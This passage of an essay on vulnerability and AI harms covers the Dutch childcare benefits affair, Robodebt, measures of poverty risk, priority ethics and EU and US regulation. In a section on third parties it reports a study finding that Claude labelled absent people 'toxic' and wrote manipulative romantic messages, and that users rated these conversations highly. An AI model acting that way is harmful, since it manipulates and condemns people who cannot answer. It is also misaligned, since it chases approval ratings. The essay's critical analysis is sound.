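Finally, affected people may have nobody to appeal to. Among the policies it studied, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) found no rule in force that gave benefits claimants a specific right to learn that an agency had used AI, challenge the AI's role or have its errors corrected. Claimants may still have an ordinary right of appeal, but a good appeal is hard to write without knowing what went wrong. According to *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), affected communities help bring AI harms to light but rarely have a say in the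 remedy.

Estimates of how much harm from AI falls on people who do not use it vary between studies. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. The paper also cites an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI more broadly, in which the vast majority harmed the person using it. *From Incidents to Insights* found harm to the public in 39% of incidents and to users in 35%.

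Part of the difference may be that generative AI makes it easy to target someone else, for instance by imitating their voice. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was a common cause, but they warn that reported incidents are probably not representative. People who don't know that an AI system harmed them can't report it, so these counts may well miss many affected parties.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

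The Dutch tax authority has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the scheme ruined many of the families it was meant to help. Before the scheme began, the cabinet rejected advice to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. It argued, in effect, that the department had to operate mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt its work.

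In 2013, the media exposed a gang that had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, and the authority began to check more applications before paying. A risk-classification model trained on correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. Officials checked these by hand and could ask parents for more documents. When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they also stopped allowances en masse for the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any individual parent.

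If officials found any error, they could set the allowance at zero. A mother who had received €12,000 but had failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare costs would then owe the authority the whole €12,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, which they did readily, she would have to repay it in 24 monthly instalments of €500. If she couldn't, they could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

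Parents had very little chance of resisting. They might not know why the payments had stopped, the authority was slow to deal with objections, and the law had no hardship clause. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Some officials had accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress.

A second parliamentary inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined fraud policy more widely and concluded that the people who needed the government most were hit hardest, because they had to give correct information under complicated rules and faced large repayments if they made mistakes. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent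 for checks.

The consequences were not only financial. DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) reports that the authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020. That figure doesn't show how many of them would have stayed at home if their parents had kept the allowance.

The affair was only partly an algorithm scandal, though people often describe it as one. The model was AI, since it learned from data, and it used applicants' nationality in a way that the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing data on dual nationality. But the model only chose whom to check. An unbiased model would have spread the injustice more evenly but not ended it, because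 politicians left out the hardship clause, officials stopped payments to whole groups, and judges approved full repayment.

It is still unclear how many people were victims. The government has compensated 44,000 people, usually counting parents as victims if the authority had stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that seven insiders say at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. They say that records showed many had received letters, but that politicians blocked the use of those records. Each person received at least €30,000, so the mistaken payments would total €600 million or more. The finance ministry says it can't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

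If the insiders are right, the government first treated whole groups of parents as fraudsters and then a large group as victims, both times without properly checking individual files. The second mistake is much less cruel, but both suggest that an agency needs reliable records of what it told each person and what that person replied.

The 2024 inquiry warned that it "could happen again tomorrow". Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes a newer dispute over algorithms that the tax authority uses for tasks such as checking returns. Reports of an investigation by the data protection authority said that half of these algorithms, more than 50, were unlawful. The tax authority thinks this is exaggerated, because the regulator's letter only questions whether the algorithms comply with privacy law. The dispute shows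 that a regulator can have serious doubts about a system years after it starts affecting people, although it doesn't show that the algorithms have ruined anyone. Most of the people affected could not have raised those doubts themselves.

### Robodebt and people who could not reply

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler technology, arithmetic that can't usefully be called AI. To recover supposed overpayments of benefits, the government used "income averaging", which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a student earned A$20,000 between January and June, then lost her job and claimed benefits until December. Averaging over the year would treat her as having earned A$10,000 while she was claiming, so she would appear to owe money. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion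 in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019.

To protect vulnerable people, staff could put a "vulnerability indicator" on a person's file, which was supposed to keep them out of the scheme or get them more help. But *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that staff applied the indicators inconsistently and that many lapsed. Some recipients were too ill or distressed to answer the letters demanding money.

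The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that vulnerability indicators never expire automatically, and that staff remove one only after contacting the person and confirming that the problem has ended. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, want a chatbot's assessment of a user to expire with the situation. Both can be right, because a chatbot user who is still struggling will probably show new signs of it in later messages, whereas a benefits recipient who can't open her post gives no sign. If her indicator lapses, the agency may take her silence for a refusal to cooperate.

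### People whom users talk about

A chatbot may also affect someone who appears only in a user's messages. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish these people from "principals". Claude acts on behalf of principals, such as users, and should give weight to their instructions. Third parties can't instruct Claude, but it should still give weight to their interests. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

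The comparison is helpful, but inspectors enforce written building codes, whereas a chatbot discussing a relationship has to judge what would be unfair to someone who isn't there. *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found some in which Claude called absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with instructions on how long to wait before replying and tactics for psychological manipulation.

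The study examined risks to users, and each of the most serious kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with these risks more often than to the average conversation. A person who receives a manipulative message is also at risk, but the study doesn't separate out the cases that might harm a third party, so we can't tell whether users liked those more as well. If they did, training on ratings could encourage the behaviour, because the recipient can't give it a thumbs-down.

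Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells his companion chatbot that his mother read his messages, and asks whether she is a narcissist. If the chatbot says yes, it condemns a woman who can't explain that she was worried about a stranger who had been writing to him. But a chatbot that always insisted on hearing both sides would fail a user whose husband takes her wages and threatens her. A chatbot can usually avoid both mistakes by judging the conduct described without diagnosing the person. It could tell the boy that wanting privacy is reasonable and suggest that he ask his mother why she looked. It could tell the woman plainly that what she describes is abuse.

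AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, can affect third parties more directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that the computer-science approach to agents doesn't explicitly account for third parties. It also favours telling third parties when they are dealing with an AI agent, partly so they can decide whether to do business with it.

Disclosure may not be enough. For example, a seller might tell an agent buying a piano for a user that her husband has just died and she must empty the house by Friday. The agent can detect her vulnerability even though she isn't its user. It may still bargain, since that is its job, but it shouldn't invent a rival offer to frighten her into selling for less. This would give her extra protection without giving her interests extra weight.

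### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Some affected parties could not object even if they knew about the system. In the Dutch affair, the children had not applied for the allowance as their parents had. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled on whether the state owed anything to the children of one affected mother. The state had recovered money from her for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* sets out the court's reasoning.

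The state had already accepted liability to the mother. The court held that this did not automatically cover her children, because the rules the state had broken existed to protect the applicant. But the state also had a duty to take the children's interests into account. They depended on the family's income, and the state could have foreseen the hardship. It had kept deducting the supposed debts from the family's other allowances, so the losses mounted. The court therefore found the state liable to the children too, but stressed that the case was exceptional and did not settle the claims of all the other children.

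This reasoning is close to Goodin's principle, because it rests on the children's dependence and the state's power over what happened to them. The case also shows why people who can't object need someone to consider them in advance. The judgment came nine years after the last year for which the state had reclaimed money, too late to give the children a more secure childhood. An agency could instead require an official to check for children in the household before recovering a large debt.

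Animals cannot sue or complain for themselves. Askell and Carlsmith include the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among the values that Claude should weigh. If a farmer asks for the cheapest way to house 10,000 hens, Claude therefore has a reason to mention what overcrowding does to them. But the list doesn't specify how much the hens' suffering should count against the farmer's costs.

Future people, to whom Goodin extends his principle, can't object in time either. Harms to them are also easy to overlook. Li and colleagues point out that the databases they used record single events and so are likely to miss damage that builds up over years, such as climate damage.

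### Which accounts notice absent people

Xu and colleagues' framework relies on cues in the conversation, so it could help with the grieving piano seller, whose messages the agent reads, but not with the Dutch parents. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to consider the vulnerability of everyone involved, but their example is about people who may be talking to it. Research ethics has a similar limitation because it focuses on consent.

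Luna's layered account of vulnerability can include absent people if someone investigates their lives. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that, before starting any compliance programme, the Australian benefits agency consult advocacy groups and work out which vulnerable people the programme might affect and how to deal with them. Such a review could have identified people too distressed to answer a letter, without any of them having to come forward.

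Pathogenic vulnerability describes the Dutch affair especially well, because a benefit meant to support families made them poorer. But this kind of vulnerability is easier to recognise once the damage has begun. Goodin's account is more useful at the start, because an agency applying it begins with its own power and asks whose interests it could harm. The agency can answer that question before it knows anyone's name. But a large system affects almost everyone a little, so the agency also has to ask who has the most at stake and the least chance of getting help elsewhere.

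The Royal Commission wanted agencies to explain in plain language when they automate decisions, to open their algorithms to independent experts and to give people a clear path to review. The woman on benefits would then know that a system sets her benefit and where to challenge the amount.

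## Risk of future harm and present deprivation

A woman on benefits may be short of money now or only in danger of becoming so. People often call her vulnerable in both cases, but the two cases need different responses. Present deprivation means being badly off now, and the obvious remedy is to supply what the person lacks. Someone at risk may lack nothing yet but needs help to avoid the danger or withstand it. A food parcel helps a hungry family but does little for a well-fed family whose only earner works on unsafe scaffolding. Accident insurance would help that family more.

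Policymakers confuse risk with deprivation partly because the same people often face both. Deprivation is also easier to see. An official can find out in one visit what a family is eating, but can only estimate what it will be eating next year. The word "vulnerable" adds to the confusion because it is also a polite term for people who are already destitute. An agency that calls hungry people vulnerable may offer them protection against future hunger when it should be giving them food now.

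### The probability of being poor

Economists who study poor countries have tried to measure risk as well as deprivation. Their simplest measure of vulnerability is the probability that a household's future consumption will fall below a poverty line. *Assessing household vulnerability to poverty from cross-sectional data* (2002) defines vulnerability to include both the risk that a household above the line will fall below it and the risk that a poor household will stay poor.

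Many more households can be vulnerable to poverty than are currently poor. Pritchett, Suryahadi and Sumarto (2000), in *Quantifying vulnerability to poverty*, set a poverty line for Indonesia that made 20% of households poor, and found that roughly 30% to 50% were vulnerable. A programme limited to the currently poor would miss vulnerable households that are above the poverty line.

A household's probability of being poor doesn't show how far below the poverty line it might fall. A worse problem, which Ligon and Schechter point out in *Measuring Vulnerability*, is that a government could improve its score by exposing poor people to more risk. Suppose the poverty line is 10 and a household is certain to consume 6. Its probability of being poor is 1. If the government replaces this certainty with an equal chance of consuming 1 or 11, the household's average consumption is still 6, but its probability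 of being poor falls to a half. The household is now much less vulnerable by this measure, even though it may be at risk of starvation.

### Adding poverty and risk

Ligon and Schechter's own measure avoids this result. In their formula, c is a household's consumption, "expected" means the average over its possible futures, and z works like a poverty line. The function U turns consumption into welfare. Welfare rises more and more slowly as consumption grows, so losing a given amount matters more to a household that has little.

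Vulnerability = [U(z) − U(expected c)] + [U(expected c) − expected U(c)]

The first bracket measures poverty by comparing the household's average consumption with the poverty line. The second measures risk, which is zero if the household knows exactly what it will have.

Suppose the line is 10 and Ann consumes 9 for certain. Ben consumes 11 today and will soon consume either 4 or 18, with equal chances, so his expected consumption is also 11. The table gives their scores when U is the natural logarithm and when it is the square root.

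| | Poverty | Risk | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, logarithm | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Ben, logarithm | −0.095 | 0.260 | 0.164 |
| Ann, square root | 0.162 | 0 | 0.162 |
| Ben, square root | −0.154 | 0.195 | 0.041 |

With the logarithm, Ben is more vulnerable than Ann, although she is poor and he isn't. With the square root, the order reverses, because that function flattens more slowly and so gives less weight to the possible fall to 4. The sizes of the scores can only be compared within one choice of U. Economists can look for evidence of how much people dislike risk, but Ligon and Schechter also let a donor choose a U that reflects its own views about risk and inequality. Whether Ann or Ben is more vulnerable may therefore be partly a moral question.

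Ligon and Schechter applied the measure to monthly food spending by 2,287 Bulgarian households in 1994. They set z at average consumption and used a function that flattens faster than the logarithm. They estimated that the average household's welfare was almost 20% lower than if every household had consumed the average amount for certain. Poverty accounted for just over half of this loss, and shocks that affected everyone accounted for about an eighth. Most of the rest was variation they couldn't explain, some of which may have been measurement error.

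The characteristics associated with vulnerability were very similar to those associated with poverty, which helps explain why policies treat the two as the same thing. But Ligon and Schechter inferred each household's risk from how much its consumption varied during the year. This method would miss the risk to a family that had eaten well every month but was about to lose its only income.

### Whether good outcomes make up for bad ones

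Suppose Ben's good outcome improves from 18 to 30, while the bad outcome is still 4 and just as likely. With the logarithm, his score drops from 0.164 to −0.091, so he no longer counts as vulnerable. Calvo and Dercon (2007), in *Vulnerability to Poverty*, reject this kind of result. They imagine a farmer who will be poor if there is a drought but not if it rains. A better harvest in the rainy year would not make her less vulnerable, because the drought would be as likely and as severe as before.

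Their measure therefore ignores anything above the poverty line. For each possible future, they work out what share of the line the person would reach, counting anything above the line as 1. They raise this share to a power between 0 and 1, average the results and subtract the average from 1. If the power is a half, Ann scores 0.051 and Ben 0.184. Ben is more vulnerable whichever power they choose, and raising his 18 to 30 would not change his score.

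Someone deciding whether to take Ben's job would reasonably care about the 30. But Calvo and Dercon's measure seems better for judging whether Ben needs protection, because a good outcome that never happens won't feed him. Their measure already allows for savings and insurance by counting what people can consume after using them. An AI company could make the mistake they warn about by reporting that a companion chatbot raises its users' average happiness. The average might rise because most users enjoy the chatbot a little more, even if a few remain just as likely to lose their friends.

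Calvo and Dercon also count people who are certain to be poor as vulnerable, because certain poverty is "a dominant, irresistible threat". Goodin takes the opposite view, that a condemned man is no longer merely vulnerable to the hangman. Including certain poverty makes it easier to rank households, but a single score doesn't show what would help each one. Ann needs more income, while Ben could insure himself, since a guaranteed 11 would bring his score below zero on Ligon and Schechter's measure. An agency should therefore look at poverty and risk separately before deciding how to help.

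Assessing each person's risk separately misses the danger that many people will be harmed at once. Calvo and Dercon describe two societies in which each person faces the same individual risks. In one, different people become poor in different years, while in the other a drought makes everyone poor at once. They argue that the society facing the drought is more vulnerable. People who rely on the same companion chatbot face a similar danger. If the company closes, they all lose the chatbot on the same day and may overwhelm the services that could help them.

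### Priority for the worse off

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* gives a reason to care about deprivation in particular. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, and a benefit to a badly off person would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. Similarly, climbers at high altitude would find it just as hard to breathe if there were nobody lower down.

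Utilitarians, who want to produce the most total well-being, also have a reason to give money to poor people, because it usually helps them more than it helps richer people. The Priority View can favour a badly off person even when a better-off person would gain more well-being. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines that we could raise either Tom's well-being from 10 to 20 or Ted's from 80 to 91. A utilitarian would help Ted, who would gain 11, while Parfit would help Tom, who would gain only 10. In the terms used for AI users, Parfit gives Tom's gain extra weight because Tom is worse off.

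It is not always obvious who is worse off. Someone may be in pain today but have had a much better life overall than a neighbour who feels fine. The Priority View could favour either of them, depending on whether it is applied to the present or to whole lives. On a need-based view, priority depends instead on how urgent the need is. In Parfit's example, a disabled person's need for a wheelchair may be more urgent than any need of an able-bodied person, even if the disabled person is better off overall.

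Being at risk does not by itself make someone worse off in any of these ways. But Parfit thinks we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they "are, or expectably are", so the Priority View can take account of the future. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, and we must choose a treatment before we know which. One treatment would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and the other would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The first has an expected benefit of 5 and the second 5.5, but Parfit would choose the first because Tom would receive its benefit if he were badly off.

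The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that this differs from choosing between Tom and Ted. If we choose the treatment with the higher expected benefit and Tom turns out to be badly off, we can tell him that we gave him the better bet, which we couldn't say if we had helped Ted instead. Parfit replies that it is reasonable to be cautious when we have to choose for someone whose wishes we don't know, and that if we can ask them, we should normally respect their answer. This seems right, and a chatbot can usually ask, but we could accept it as a rule about choosing for other people without accepting the Priority View.

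### Whether exposure is already a grievance

Parents who put a gate at the top of the stairs are protecting a child who isn't badly off. They have a duty to prevent a fall because the child is at risk of one. It is harder to say whether people at risk of harm have grounds for complaint if the harm never happens.

Calvo and Dercon note in *Vulnerability to individual and aggregate poverty* that exposure to hardship causes distress even if the hardship never comes. But people can be in danger without knowing it. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Rowe in which Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a bench and hasn't noticed her. She has connected the gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and it will fire if the machine draws number 13.

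Suppose another ball is drawn and Adam never finds out. Rowe argues that the risk itself didn't harm him. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and could predict the draw perfectly would have paid nothing to remove the risk.

Stefánsson replies that risk should be understood as the judgment of an ideal reasoner who knows the relevant facts as well as anyone could. If that reasoner could predict the draw perfectly, Adam was never at risk. If not, the risk was a fact about the world and could damage his interest in being safe. This answers Rowe's objection, but it has the drawback that the more of the future an ideal reasoner could predict, the fewer of our lucky escapes involved any risk.

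Adam's complaint may not depend on this dispute. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) argues that risk is rarely, if ever, harmful, so its moral importance must come from something else. Beth had no right to risk Adam's life, and he could object to that without showing that she made his life worse. The nurse who read her neighbour's medical file wronged the neighbour in much the same way.

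### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Even if people can complain about a risk, we need to know how strong their complaint is. Its strength is especially important to contractualists, who think an action is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we must choose between two vaccines. One would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

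If we judge by prospects, we consider what each child can expect before we act. Let full health be worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safe one 8, so we should choose the risky one. We could tell every child's parents that we did what was best for their child. If we judge by outcomes, we consider how strongly anyone could object once the results are in. With the risky vaccine, about 1,000 children would probably die from the virus, and a dead child has lost far more than a child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the safe one.

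Frick prefers to judge by prospects, but Rüger thinks this can understate a serious harm. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 strong and one weak. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the strong ones, leaving 25 people with minor disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her on both approaches.

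But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Suppose also that a disfigured hostage's life is worth 9.5. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. If you judge by prospects, you should now let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger finds it hard to see why painting the boxes should make that acceptable, and this is a strong objection to judging by prospects.

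An AI company may know that a feature will seriously harm a few of its millions of users without knowing which ones. It shouldn't dismiss that harm on the grounds that each user will probably benefit. But almost anything a company offers to 100 million people will go badly wrong for somebody. If the worst individual outcome always determined whether to release a product, the company could hardly offer anything useful.

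It seems best to consider people's prospects when deciding whom to protect, and what actually happened when deciding whom to compensate. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, imagines that Alice has a 99% chance of dying and we cure somebody else's headache instead of helping her. If she survives, she still has a legitimate complaint about how we treated her, and only her prospects explain why. However, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a view based on prospects can't explain why people injured by a risky but useful practice should receive compensation.

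### A user in crisis and a user becoming reliant

Suppose a chatbot company has one team free for a year. The team could either improve how the chatbot responds to people who say they want to kill themselves or redesign a feature that is slowly making many contented users too reliant on the chatbot. The users in crisis are suffering now and are in great danger. The contented users are not badly off, and each runs only a small risk.

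Health services face a similar choice between treating sick people and preventing illness in healthy ones. Reducing a tiny risk can save many lives if enough people face it. Kelleher gives the example of 300 million people who each have a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from a disease. Halving that chance would prevent 30 deaths, although no individual would notice the difference.

The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks people in immediate danger have a stronger claim to help than people who might be harmed later. Suppose there are five tablets. Alice will die unless she gets all five, while five other people each have a one in five chance of dying later unless they get one. Either choice can be expected to save one life, but Daniels would treat Alice. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler answer that the person who would otherwise die later is just as real as Alice and has an equal claim.

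Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice's claim is the strongest, but doubts that this settles what we should do. If one automatic gun is about to shoot a particular prisoner, another is about to shoot one of a thousand prisoners at random, and we can stop only one gun, Kelleher sees no reason to prefer stopping either. All of these philosophers accept that prevention should come first when it would save more lives.

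So the company can't ignore reliance just because the risk to each user is small. Suppose better crisis responses would prevent 20 suicides in a year, while the redesign would reduce the chance of severe isolation by 1 in 10,000 for each of five million users. The redesign would then spare 500 people from isolation. Comparing the two totals isn't enough, because severe isolation is usually much less bad than death. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death, but that a million cases of paraplegia could. Isolation is somewhere in between, and 500 cases don't seem enough to outweigh 20 deaths. The company should put the team on crisis responses first and find other people for the redesign. A large company can probably afford to do both.

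The company might reply that contented users can protect themselves by spending less time with the chatbot. Kelleher considers a similar argument about people who could lower their own health risks by eating better. One problem with this argument is that people can't be expected to make much effort to avoid a tiny risk. Each evening with the chatbot adds very little to a user's reliance, so stopping on any one evening hardly seems worthwhile. The company can reduce the risk for everyone at once by changing the feature.

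A user can be in crisis and becoming reliant on a chatbot at the same time. A man who turns to a chatbot whenever he panics may need calm reassurance tonight, even if another night of it makes him less likely to phone his brother next time. The chatbot should deal with the panic first, because he is suffering now and his reliance will grow only slowly. But if he contacts it only when he panics, a calmer conversation in which to mention his brother may never come. The chatbot should therefore mention his brother once the man has calmed down, even if that is in the same conversation.

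### Which of the four are badly off

The 15-year-old is content, so he has no claim to priority as someone who is badly off now. But he is exposed to whatever the company does to his AI companion. This exposure is a reason to give him extra protection, though not to give his interests extra weight. If the company takes careless risks with something he relies on, he can object even if the companion never changes.

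The surgeon grieving at two in the morning is badly off now, although her life as a whole has probably gone better than most. A view that gives priority to people who are suffering now would favour her, while one that looks at whole lives might favour almost anyone else. The chatbot doesn't have to choose between her and another user, so it can respond to her grief. She is less exposed to future harm than the boy because she has friends.

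The lawyer isn't badly off, and he would be right to object if the assistant treated him as though he were. But he can have an urgent need without being worse off overall, like Parfit's disabled person who needs a wheelchair. He needs a way to check his contracts. The assistant usually reads them correctly, but that doesn't make up for a misread clause that loses a case, just as a good harvest doesn't protect the farmer from drought.

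The woman on benefits may be both deprived and at risk. If the system pays her too little, the agency should correct the amount and pay what it owes her, but she will be just as exposed to the next mistake. Regularly checking the system would reduce that risk, but if her money is already short, she would still need help with this month's rent.

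## How laws and AI developers define vulnerable people

A benefits agency might check its system regularly only if the law requires it. Lawmakers who write such a requirement, like companies that write rules for their chatbots, have to decide whom to protect, and so have to adopt some account of vulnerability, even if it is only a list. Most of these laws and company rules start from groups, above all children, but several also protect everyone or respond to what a person is going through.

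### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some ways of exploiting vulnerable people since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) sets four conditions, and a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation".
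3. This has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define vulnerability. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the word broadly, to include any cognitive, emotional or physical weakness that can affect a person's decisions. But they interpret the Act's phrase "due to" strictly, so the weakness has to come from belonging to one of the three groups. An AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture exploits a curiosity that comes with their age. A scam that fools people of every age presumably doesn't exploit a 70-year-old victim's age.

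The social and economic category covers people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and may cover someone who is temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt. It doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Fineman would see that as a reason to protect lonely people.

Lonely adults still have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation and deception whoever the target is. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent. But the ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has neither requirement, because the Commission assumes that people in the three groups are already less able to protect themselves. A regulator would therefore have to prove more to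 protect a lonely adult than a lonely 15-year-old using the same companion app.

Under the guidelines, regulators deciding whether a harm is significant should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A harm that is minor for most people may therefore be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities.

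This lower threshold could reflect the greater harm that vulnerable people suffer, or it could give their interests extra weight. Suppose a system tricks two customers out of €200 each, and one of them lives on €900 a month. She probably suffers more from the loss, so a regulator who measured the harm accurately would already treat her case as worse. To give her interests extra weight, the regulator would have to count the same amount of suffering for more when it happens to her. The Commission's main reason is that vulnerable groups are more susceptible to harm, which supports measuring their harm carefully but not giving their interests extra weight.

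The ban applies only to systems that distort people's behaviour, so it leaves out most affected parties. It can protect people who never use a system if a user harms them, as when a chatbot pushes discontented migrants towards violence. But the Dutch tax authority ruined parents without distorting their behaviour. The Commission adds that a system with an accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically exploit them, though it may if the provider knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause harm, but does nothing. The Act deals with systems that assess claims for public benefits mainly by classing them as high-risk, so it regulates them but doesn't ban them.

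### The average consumer and digital vulnerability

European consumer law assumes by default that people can look after themselves. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts judge most sales methods by their effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge decides how a typical person would react to an advert, and doesn't have to count how many people it misled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice made this standard a little more realistic by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

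The directive makes an exception for groups that are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could foresee that an advert would particularly affect such a group, a court asks how it would affect an average member of that group. So a company that sells a miracle cure to cancer patients can't defend itself by showing that healthy people wouldn't believe the advert.

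The legal scholar Natali Helberger and her colleagues think this division between average and vulnerable consumers does not work online. A shop assistant may know nothing about a customer, but a company with a website can record what she does for years, test different versions of a page on her and learn when she is likely to give in. Helberger and colleagues call the resulting exposure digital vulnerability. They think it affects everyone who uses such services and comes from the services' design and the company's greater knowledge and power. They would therefore expect companies to make their designs fair without first asking which customers are vulnerable.

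This proposal shares Fineman's starting point but is more specific about where the danger comes from and who could remove it. It also has a practical advantage, because a company can follow a design rule that protects everyone without finding out who is vulnerable. To follow a rule about vulnerable groups, a company may have to identify their members, which could mean collecting details about people's health or debts.

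Consumer groups and some policy experts disagree about how much of this view the law should adopt. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, recommends changing the definition of the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls a fundamental change unnecessary and suggests writing the recent case law into the new act's introductory text.

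On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would forbid traders to design websites or apps in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This rule is close to what Helberger and colleagues want, because it doesn't depend on who the consumer is. But the proposal also keeps a separate test for vulnerable consumers, replacing "infirmity" with disability and adding "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Bereavement could well qualify, so the proposal may protect grieving adults whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out.

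A rule on personalised prices is weaker. It would ban traders from using profiling to set prices in a way that is likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, but only if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the customer belongs to one of these groups. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out, which protects privacy but leaves some vulnerable customers unprotected. For example, an airline might find that people who search at midnight for a flight the next morning will pay very high prices. Many of them may be travelling to a deathbed or a funeral, but if the airline doesn't know which ones, it could charge them all more.

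The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it still relies too much on users to avoid manipulation.

### Layers in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions vulnerable people, especially children, without defining who they are. In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities gave examples including patients, asylum seekers, employees, and any case of imbalance between a person and the organisation that uses their data. Employees rarely appear on lists of vulnerable groups, but the authorities included them because they can't easily refuse their employer. This reasoning is closer to Goodin's, which is about dependence, than to a list based on people's characteristics.

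Another legal scholar, Gianclaudio Malgieri, interprets the GDPR by applying Luna's idea of layers to everyone whose data an organisation uses. Malgieri distinguishes being unable to understand or refuse the use of one's data from being especially exposed to the effects of that use. The woman on benefits might understand exactly what the agency does with her data and still lose her home because of it.

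The GDPR already requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they begin, and they could look for people's layers of vulnerability at that point. Malgieri's reading therefore gives these organisations a legal duty to carry out Luna's procedure, which no one had before. But the GDPR doesn't mention layers, so an organisation could still consider only a short list of vulnerable groups. The regulation also protects people only when someone processes their personal data, so it offers little to a child whose father spends every evening with a companion chatbot and never mentions her.

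### Companion chatbots and minors

In the United States, lawsuits over teenagers' deaths helped persuade legislators to regulate companion chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide.

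Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws don't all rely on the same account of vulnerability:

- All twelve require companies to tell every user that they are talking to an AI system, which treats the risk of being misled as universal.
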